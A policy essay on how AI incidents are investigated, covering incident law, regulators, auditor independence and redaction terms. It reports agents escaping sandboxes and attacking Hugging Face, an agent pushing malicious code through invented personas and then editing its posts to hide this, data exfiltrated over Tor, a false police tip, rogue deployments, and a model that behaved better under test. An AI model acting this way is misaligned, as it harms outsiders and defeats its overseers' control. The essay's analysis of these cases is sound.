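California's law defines reportable incidents narrowly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so lawyers could still dispute the state's view that the attack did not qualify.

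KQED also contrasts the law with California's rules on data breaches, which require a hacked company to tell the public. Under SB 53, developers report incidents to the state, which keeps the reports confidential. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong and that his work on the subject isn't finished.

Deadlines that start at discovery also do not address slow detection. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline and still left the police with a false report for most of the summer.

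The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. The AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts and examine a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, so OpenAI might argue that most of the agents aren't covered, because they ran on a model the company never meant to release. Even where the powers apply, the AI Office's main task is to decide whether a company met its legal obligations, which may not require a full explanation of what its agents did.

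Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Unlike METR, the FTC can find out what staff knew and when, and it planned to make senior executives testify.

The FTC polices unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and that legal basis determines what it will do with the information it gathers. It might reasonably ask whether OpenAI's public promises about safety matched its practice. It has less reason to examine how agents on a message board persuaded one another to attack, though the other developers could learn more from that. Its findings may also stay private for a long time. The agency confirmed that it had issued the subpoenas but declined to comment further,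 according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Federal prosecutors can also investigate. In December the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use advanced AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department expects companies to have strict internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly. The department also insisted that it would not become a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance gives companies that fear prosecution another reason to investigate themselves well, but they still run those investigations.

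The most useful federal text so far may be the voluntary guidance that three agencies published in October. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and the guidance treats near misses separately. The conduct of OpenAI's agents would arguably have met this definition by 26 May. The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and find the root cause before they restart a system. An investigating agency could adopt much of this voluntary guidance unchanged.

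### Expertise and speed

Critics can reasonably doubt that a new agency would understand the evidence it seized. Few people can interpret the behaviour of a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than a government would. METR's three investigators also needed about $400,000 worth of computing to read the transcripts. An agency that subpoenaed the same files without similar resources would learn little from them.

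The NTSB fills gaps in its expertise partly by borrowing the manufacturers' engineers, and an AI agency could do the same. It could also hire METR or another research group for a particular case, which would bring in the skills of an invited investigator without letting the developer choose the questions. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because many outside experts used to work for developers or hope to work with them again. But the agency would sign the contract and decide what to publish.

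Speed is a harder problem for a public body to solve. The NTSB took 23 months to finish its report on the Mountain View crash, whereas METR and OpenAI both published within seven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. By the time a two-year investigation of a language model ended, the developer would have long since replaced the model.

Setting up an agency also takes time. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, a similar body that investigates accidents at chemical plants, in 1990, but it did not start work until 1998. AI may advance too quickly for legislators to wait that long.

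An agency can publish some findings before its final report. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations at any stage. The board corrected Tesla's selective account of the warnings to Walter Huang less than three months after the company gave it. An AI agency could also publish early facts and leave disputed questions for later. Congress could place the first investigators in an existing agency, which would be quicker than founding a new one but would make them somewhat less independent.

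Private investigators will probably still be faster than a public agency. That is an argument for having both, because a quick report from METR and a slower one from an agency would answer different questions. The investigators OpenAI invited had a reasonable account of the agents' behaviour by the end of August. Three months later, nobody had a comparable account of the staff's decisions, so even a slow agency would have had something to add.

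### Who controls the investigators

A government that can compel evidence can also use that power against companies it dislikes. The FTC's inquiry shows how hard this is to rule out. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group, and the other two leaders are the defence official Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. In October, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid blame.

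The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company filed to sell its shares to the public. In that filing, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because OpenAI had received the same kind of demand for documents, and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, though it did not name them. Anthropic also has an interest in describing scrutiny as unfair. But the FTC's chairman helps to run the president's AI policy, so the agency can't easily prove that politics didn't influence the timing.

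Political control can make investigators too gentle as well as too harsh. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it. At its first formal meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that by mid-November the task force was urging agencies to limit companies' liability for incidents they reported. There is a decent argument for that change, since the threat of punishment may discourage disclosure. Still, the official line had gone from threats to reassurance in about a month, and an investigation's conclusions should not change that quickly.

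The NTSB's structure is meant to prevent political abuse. Fixed terms and limits on how many members can belong to one party make it harder for a president to fill the board with loyalists, and because the board can't punish anyone, a president has less reason to use it against opponents. But in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. If a president can remove members at will, a fixed term offers much less protection than the statute suggests. The requirement to publish the evidence may then be the stronger safeguard, because readers can more easily spot a politically convenient conclusion when they can check it against the records.

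### Public bodies that keep secrets

Governments don't always publish their testing rules. The White House, for example, has not released its framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Emergent reports that the National Security Agency and a centre in the Commerce Department test models before release, under a voluntary executive order of June 2026. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the testers look for, what counts as a failure, or what happens to a developer whose model fails. People would rightly criticise a company that withheld its testing rules in this way.

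The reporting system that Emil Michael is building could have the same weakness. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An official who needs to stop an attack may have good reason to keep a warning secret. But if the reports go only to defence and intelligence officials, the public will depend on the government's discretion instead of the developer's.

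Congress could require an investigating agency to publish its findings and allow it to withhold only specified kinds of material. The NTSB works under similar rules. The law restricts what the NTSB can disclose about trade secrets, and the agency publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio. An AI agency would have more to withhold, since an AI transcript can contain working attacks. The law could still require the agency to publish a redaction statement like the one METR published.

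The UK's AI Security Institute is a test case for how a public body behaves when the incident is its own. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It relies on companies to give it access voluntarily and can't force a developer to hand over a model, so it lacks the legal powers that Arnold and Llerena want.

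AISI's *Incident Report* is admirable in many ways. The institute published it in early August, little more than a week after its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been testing seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

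In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found the messages and reused that agent's accounts.

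The institute accepted some of the blame, admitting that faulty instructions had led some agents to believe the task was impossible within the rules and that it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. A 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI's report doesn't explain as directly why its staff let the June evaluation continue.

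But the institute was also defending its reputation. It describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and emphasises that it contained the incident within an hour of discovering it. The same post dates the agents' activity to 25 to 28 July, so some of it had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute says the incident happened in "a controlled evaluation", although the agents had been contacting strangers on the open internet. It also presents the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover, which is true of its mission, but it hadn't planned to uncover it by exposing a volunteer programmer to an agent.

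These habits are common to any organisation explaining its own mistake, and they are fairly mild here. Congress took accident investigation away from the Department of Transportation because of the same habits. A government body that tests AI models can cause an incident, so it shouldn't be the only one to investigate it. The institute seems to have recognised this, because it said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. It was still working out the scope with METR, so a public body was negotiating with its own investigator over what the investigator could ask, as OpenAI had been a week earlier.

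## Does being chosen or paid by the developer change the findings?

Investigators who depend on the organisation they are investigating may go easy on it because they want the fee or hope to be hired again. They may also need its permission to do similar work later, even if that work is unpaid. Members of the team may have friends at the organisation or want to work there.

Refusing payment from a developer removes the incentive to protect current and future fees, but an investigator may still be influenced by personal ties or its need for access. For a group like METR, access may be the bigger worry. Its donors pay it to study the most advanced models, which it can't do unless a handful of companies give it access. An accounting firm that offends a client has more alternatives, since it can look for another among thousands.

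These pressures are hard to measure in AI, because investigators have rarely examined the same incident under different terms. Other industries offer better evidence.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Many of these factories choose and pay a private auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

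The study covered all 473 factories subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the existing rules. Under the new rules, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

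The old system was nearly useless. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors probably didn't take them. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to comply but high enough to be believable. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

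The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the reform made existing auditors more honest rather than only attracting honest ones.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

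Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from who chose the auditors, who paid them or who checked them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks on the readings, a factory could bribe even an auditor it hadn't chosen, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories did the hiring.

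AI investigators probably don't distort their findings on this scale. The Gujarat auditors sold made-up numbers at low prices, and nothing suggests that METR or CrowdStrike made anything up. The cases also differ in what can be checked, since engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later but have no instrument to measure why an agent attacked Hugging Face.

More worryingly, auditors in Gujarat falsified readings even though the state already certified them, could strike off dishonest ones, and barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. A licensing scheme for AI verifiers could fail in the same way if the government rarely checked their work.

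### Drug trials and company accounts

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, although their methods were no worse by the usual measures.

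A sponsor can influence a study's findings without falsifying anything by choosing what to test. For instance, it can compare its drug with a poorly chosen dose of a competitor's. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so which of two drugs looked better often depended on who had paid. Some of this pattern may be innocent, since companies prefer to fund trials they expect to win.

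This evidence applies fairly well to AI, because OpenAI also influenced METR's investigation mainly by choosing the questions. The drug evidence would lead us to expect careful work on a favourable set of questions. But the percentages do not apply to AI, because medical researchers can compare thousands of trials, whereas AI has had only a few outside incident investigations, each on different terms.

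Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but a separate board now checks the auditors' work. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted consulting for audit clients and created the oversight board, which some people want to copy for AI.

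In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries let in inspectors from the US audit oversight board, and others did not. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Clients paid both groups of auditors, so the threat of inspection seems to have made a difference by itself.

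The evidence on fees is less clear. Mark DeFond and colleagues found in 2002 that auditors who earned large consulting fees from struggling clients were no less willing to warn that those clients might fail. But a study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggests that fees can affect findings. It compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

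AI investigators face less outside discipline than accountants do. No inspector checks their work, and they are less likely to be sued, as auditors sometimes are by investors after missing a fraud. We should therefore be cautious about applying the studies that found fees harmless in accounting to AI investigations.

### What METR admits

The most direct evidence about AI comes from METR, which admits that its wish not to deter future invitations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting its report on OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions. Few investigators would volunteer this, and the admission makes METR more credible. It also shows that an unpaid investigator can feel the same pressure as a paid one. METR says it changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Such changes can affect how alarmed a reader feels even when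 every fact remains correct. Some may have been improvements, but outsiders can't judge without the earlier drafts.

METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. The $400,000 of credit it used at OpenAI is unlikely to have made it much more favorable to the company. The credit was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced the same month, METR spent it on the investigation itself, and a donor could replace it. OpenAI's unusually high usage limits probably mattered more to METR, because it could not have read so much material in six days without them and only OpenAI could raise them.

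METR contradicted OpenAI about why the agents had attacked, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with it in November for further work. This is a decent sign that an evaluator can disagree with a developer and be invited back. But they disagreed about the agents' motives, and METR didn't accuse any executive of anything. We also don't know which other groups OpenAI considered and rejected, or whether it expected them to be harsher.

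Developers' worries about secrecy could make the pressure on reviewers worse. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that people involved in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed banning reviewers from working at two developers at once. The developers fear that reviewers could carry trade secrets to a competitor. That fear is reasonable, but a reviewer who can work with only one developer at a time would find it much harder to risk offending that developer.

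### Anthropic pays Faculty

Anthropic first chose a paid evaluator, Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty. It announced on 18 September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that Faculty would attack its models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

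Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic said neither source exists yet. The company was unusually candid in conceding that somebody else should pay. Still, Anthropic chose to start before anyone had set up an alternative, and METR was already working inside the company without a fee.

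Accenture has other business with Anthropic besides the evaluation contract. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. By September, according to Stanciuc, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture helps other companies adopt Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales.

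Accenture therefore seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business with the developer. Pooled funding would not solve this, because Faculty's parent company, Accenture, would still want Claude to do well even if a government paid Faculty's entire bill.

Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It is a huge consulting firm and could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, which a small specialist might not. It also knows how businesses use AI, which Anthropic gave as a reason for choosing it. The Cruise report shows that a firm can harshly criticize the client paying it, but Cruise's lawyers did not sell robotaxis, whereas Accenture sells AI services.

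### Anthropic turns down the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' fees because the British government funds it, but it still relies on developers to provide their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing. Anthropic announced METR's inquiry the same day.

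A month earlier, the institute had published its unflattering account of what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did during the hacking exercise. The evidence doesn't establish that the refusal was punishment for that account. National politics may have played a part, since Semafor describes a fear in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models. Anthropic also continued to work with the institute on the July incident and published an assessment of it in October.

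Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the refusal shows that a publicly funded evaluator can still lose access. Other evaluators will have noticed. If they can't tell whether criticism led to a refusal, the cautious response is to criticise less, and a developer can benefit from that caution without intending to punish anyone.

### Job offers and rival investors

Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. Bak-Coleman notes that an evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR doesn't appear to have hidden it. But this is a real case of the gap in AEF-1 that his story of the evaluator and his sister illustrated, because METR could truthfully answer "no" to the checklist's question about staff who also work for the developer.

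The checklist also doesn't cover evaluators who recently left the developer. Bak-Coleman's example is a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited on a METR report evaluating OpenAI and other companies. The checklist published with that report doesn't mention his earlier job. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years.

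None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Former employees often best understand a developer's systems, and some leave because they disagree with the company. Disclosure lets readers judge a former employee for themselves. Current job talks are different because the evaluator's next salary may depend on the people who will read the draft. METR could have let this evaluator explain the technical evidence but kept them out of decisions about the conclusions. American heart specialists use a similar rule for writing treatment guidelines. Panel members with a relevant financial tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

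A financial tie to a developer's competitor could make an evaluator harsher. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not disqualify it. A minority investor may have no influence over Goodfire's work, but OpenAI could use the connection to dismiss an unwelcome report.

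### Reputation, and the case for more audits

Defenders of paid auditors often argue that an auditor won't risk its reputation, its most valuable asset, for one client. The Gujarat researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they expect reputation to work better in industries with only a few auditors. But they also point out that a reputation for leniency attracts clients, and that reports have not stayed reliable even in very concentrated markets in the United States. Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it approved Enron's accounts.

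Reputation also works only if people eventually find out that a report was wrong. Prosecutors later tested the conclusions of Cruise's lawyers because they could obtain the evidence. If METR had missed something important in OpenAI's transcripts, few people would be able to tell.

Besides developers, METR's audience includes its donors, other researchers and members of Congress. They all want accurate information, and METR would lose its influence if they stopped believing it. This probably protects the accuracy of its main factual claims quite well, but it offers less protection against a gentle tone or an omission, which readers are unlikely to detect.

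Some of these audiences may also reward alarming findings. Besides the evaluators who could expect some of the work, at least one signatory of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter has another interest in audits. Bak-Coleman notes that this signatory used to be METR's chief operating officer and still sits on its board. The Forum lists him as a co-founder of an AI insurance business, and insurers also stand to gain from audits because they need somebody to assess the risks they cover. Bak-Coleman adds that many of the Forum's members grew with money from donors worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He considers such predictions crankish, so he is hardly neutral about these groups, but the financial connections exist whether or not the donors are right.

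An evaluator that wants both more audits and happy developers could write alarming things about AI models while being polite about the companies that build them, so the two interests don't simply cancel out. METR's report on OpenAI fits this description, although the scope OpenAI set explains most of this pattern. We should probably trust such an evaluator more when it criticises a company's managers than when it finds that a model is dangerous, because criticising managers puts its access at risk.

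### Which remedies would help

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or public funding as a remedy. Developers could pay into a common fund, or the government could contribute. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, favours more federal support for independent auditing and suggests providing computing power and data as well as money. Such support would let an evaluator like METR pay for its own analysis.

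Anthropic and Accenture have each promised at least $1 billion, so money is not the main obstacle. Somebody would have to run the fund and decide which evaluators to pay. A fund alone would still let developers shop around for a friendly evaluator, a problem Duflo and colleagues warn about with auditors.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a favourable evaluator, and a lenient report could not earn an evaluator another invitation. But a lottery could easily send the wrong team, because SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Goodfire in the internal workings of models. An independent body could instead choose among the qualified groups, and the developer could object only for a stated reason such as a conflict of interest. For complicated work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, because an auditor needs time to learn how the client operates.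 AI investigators seem to need that time too, judging by METR's three visits to OpenAI.

Making evaluators move on after a fixed term would prevent some cosy relationships, but the main argument against frequent rotation is that it would discard knowledge that takes months to acquire. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory didn't prevent false reports, perhaps because auditors still needed a good reputation with other factories. American regulators require the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years but let the same firm continue. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported making the firms rotate too, but Congress left that out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Replacing the lead evaluator while keeping most of the team might be a sensible compromise for AI.

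Cooling-off periods reduce the risk that a job offer will influence an audit. Under American law, if a senior member of an audit team takes a top financial post at a client, the audit firm generally can't audit that client for a year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make a job offer in the middle of an assessment less tempting. But a long ban could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators, because developers employ many of the people with the right skills and pay them very well. Requiring evaluators to step back from an assessment as soon as job talks begin would restrict them much less.

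Back-checks are probably the best place to start, because they don't require anyone to agree to a new way of choosing or paying evaluators. A second team could reread a random sample of the transcripts behind a report and see whether it reached the same conclusions. At OpenAI, for example, it could have repeated METR's hurried sorting of 100 agents by motive. The second team could work on the developer's premises, so little additional confidential information would leave the company.

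The second team would need a different source of income and no say in whether the first team was hired again. Otherwise, the two might protect each other. Duflo and colleagues raise a similar worry about Gujarat, where the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The developer would also have to give the second team access, and a developer that disliked the first report could refuse unless a law or an agreement signed before the incident required it.

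## What non-disclosure and redaction terms do to published findings

An investigator with no stake in the outcome can still mislead readers if the developer controls what the report may contain. Some contracts let the developer forbid the investigator from disclosing anything, while others only let it comment on a draft. Readers who don't know which terms applied can't tell whether a report contains no bad news because the investigator found none or because the contract kept it out.

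### Five sets of terms

| Term | What the developer can do | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Total secrecy | Forbid the investigator to publish anything, sometimes even the fact that an investigation took place | Nothing, because investigators would be silent whatever they had found |
| Prior approval | Block a report, or hold it back until the investigator changes it | Little from a reassuring report, because a worrying one might never have appeared |
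| Unlimited redaction | Remove any non-public information, but not stop publication | That the investigator stands by what is left; the rest depends on whether the investigator can describe the cuts |
| Redaction in fixed categories | Remove only specified material, such as trade secrets or security details | That bad news probably survived, unless it also revealed a protected secret |
| Comment only | Point out errors and ask for changes, which the investigator can refuse | Roughly what the investigator believes, apart from any softening to stay on good terms |

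Non-disclosure and redaction terms overlap in practice. Almost everything an investigator learns inside an AI company is non-public, so a developer with an unlimited right to redact could remove nearly everything from a report except its conclusions. Limiting redaction to fixed categories protects readers only if the categories are narrow, and "commercially sensitive information" could cover most of what explains an AI model's behaviour.

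Under the stricter terms, a critical report deserves more trust than a reassuring one, because it was published even though the developer had a reason to stop it. Whether the investigator can say that something is missing also matters a lot.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose outsiders investigate 1,000 incidents, 300 of which involve a serious problem the developer has not admitted. The investigators find the problem in 240 of those cases (80%), miss it in 60, and never raise a false alarm. A "clean" report is one that mentions no serious problem.

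| What happens to bad findings | Clean reports | Clean reports that hide a serious problem | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators publish them all | 760 | 60 | 8% |
| Half vanish without trace | 880 | 180 | 20% |
| All vanish without trace | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Half vanish, but a flag marks every removal | 760 without a flag | 60 | 8% |

Before reading a report, a reader should put the chance of a serious problem at 30%. If investigators can publish freely, a clean report lowers that chance to about 8%. If non-disclosure or redaction terms remove half of the bad findings, the same clean report lowers it only to about 20%. If they remove all of the bad findings, a clean report provides no reassurance.

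If *p* is the chance of a problem before the investigation, *d* the share of problems that investigators find, and *s* the share of those findings withheld from the published report, the chance of a problem after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d* + *ds*) / (1 − *pd* + *pds*).

Flags restore the value of a clean report without forcing the developer to reveal its secrets. But they become much less useful if developers also remove harmless material. Suppose developers cut harmless material from half of the 760 reports in which investigators found nothing, and every cut gets the same flag. Readers would then see 500 flagged reports with no serious findings, of which 380 had harmless cuts and 120 had a serious finding removed. Investigators also missed a problem in 30 of the 380. That makes 150 problems in 500 reports, or 30%, so a reader of a flagged report has learned nothing about whether there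 was a problem. A useful flag therefore has to state whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

A developer with a right of prior approval might block whole reports instead of editing them. If it blocked 120 of the 240 reports with serious findings, out of 1,000 in total, a clean report would still leave an 8% chance of a serious problem, but the public record would be misleading. Readers would see serious findings in 120 of 880 published reports, or about 14%, when investigators had made them in 24% of cases. A public list of investigations under way would help, because people could ask what had happened to the missing reports.

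These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. The example also assumes that a serious problem either exists or doesn't, that readers know how often findings disappear, and that investigators find just as much whatever the publication terms. Developers would dispute the last assumption, since they may show more to an investigator who can't publish it. If free publication cut the detection rate from 80% to 40%, a clean report would leave about a 20% chance of a serious problem, the same as when investigators find 80% of the problems and half of those findings disappear. Strict terms could be worth accepting if they secured that much more access. Flags would be better if developers granted the same access with them.

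### From silence to redaction statements

METR did some of its early work for developers under non-disclosure agreements and without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed. Some people came to believe that METR oversaw the leading developers and would raise the alarm if it saw anything frightening. METR had to explain publicly that it had not audited anyone. People had been reassured by its silence, but the agreements could have kept METR quiet whatever it found.

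Some other early arrangements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. By October 2025, METR had better terms for at least one kind of work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to take actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full draft and the redacted version, so an outsider could compare them and comment on the cuts. METR warned that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

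METR did something similar in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In the full review, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Anthropic revised its report while METR was working, which could have hidden the weaknesses of the original. METR reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately, published both reviews, and recommended that readers use the first.

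METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also said publicly that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak, and that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither organisation knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real company's systems during a test in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August, so METR could not have included it in its review even with complete freedom to publish.

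In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic document, about the risk from AI systems that do AI research. METR judged that the document did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

In the same review, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the document depended heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A developer can therefore withhold evidence from its own report without redacting anything, and a reviewer who checks only the redactions will not object to the omission.

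### A pilot with a silent exit

In February, METR had also begun a pilot assessment of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

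The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies could not block the report's unwelcome conclusion that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not ones that could survive a serious attempt to shut them down.

However, any company could have left the pilot without explanation before approving the use of its information, and METR would have kept quiet about it. All four stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. The blocked reports in the worked example raise the same problem. METR could have avoided it by announcing the participants at the start, but fewer companies might then have joined, since METR let companies leave unannounced partly to protect its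 relationships with them.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Anonymising information lets readers learn about the industry while protecting the company concerned. For example, if a report revealed that one of four companies barely monitored its agents, without identifying which one, customers of all four would have reason to worry, but none of the companies would have to answer for it.

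METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgment. It also says it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note. In the worked example, if investigators failed to flag a quarter of the removals that mattered, a clean and unflagged report would mean about 11% instead of 8%. That difference is modest, but readers can't estimate how often investigators fail to flag such removals.

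METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author does some of this, but METR's relationships with the companies also influenced its judgment calls. Redaction statements don't cover claims that an investigator chose not to include.

### Thirty excerpts from OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's right to redact the August report on the Hugging Face attack was just as broad, but METR negotiated wording to describe the cuts.

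The largest cut described was to direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report included more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased other excerpts, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets and adding angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. One agent's realisation that it could see traces of other agents' activity appears only as a paraphrase, while another's excitement at finding the message board is quoted directly.

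Paraphrases are probably enough to establish what the agents did, but they are worse evidence of motive, because a small change of wording can make an agent seem more or less aware that it was breaking the rules. Other researchers can dispute METR's reading of the 30 raw excerpts, but they have only METR's reading of the rest. Readers can still tell which quotations are raw and which are paraphrased, which they can't do with OpenAI's own report.

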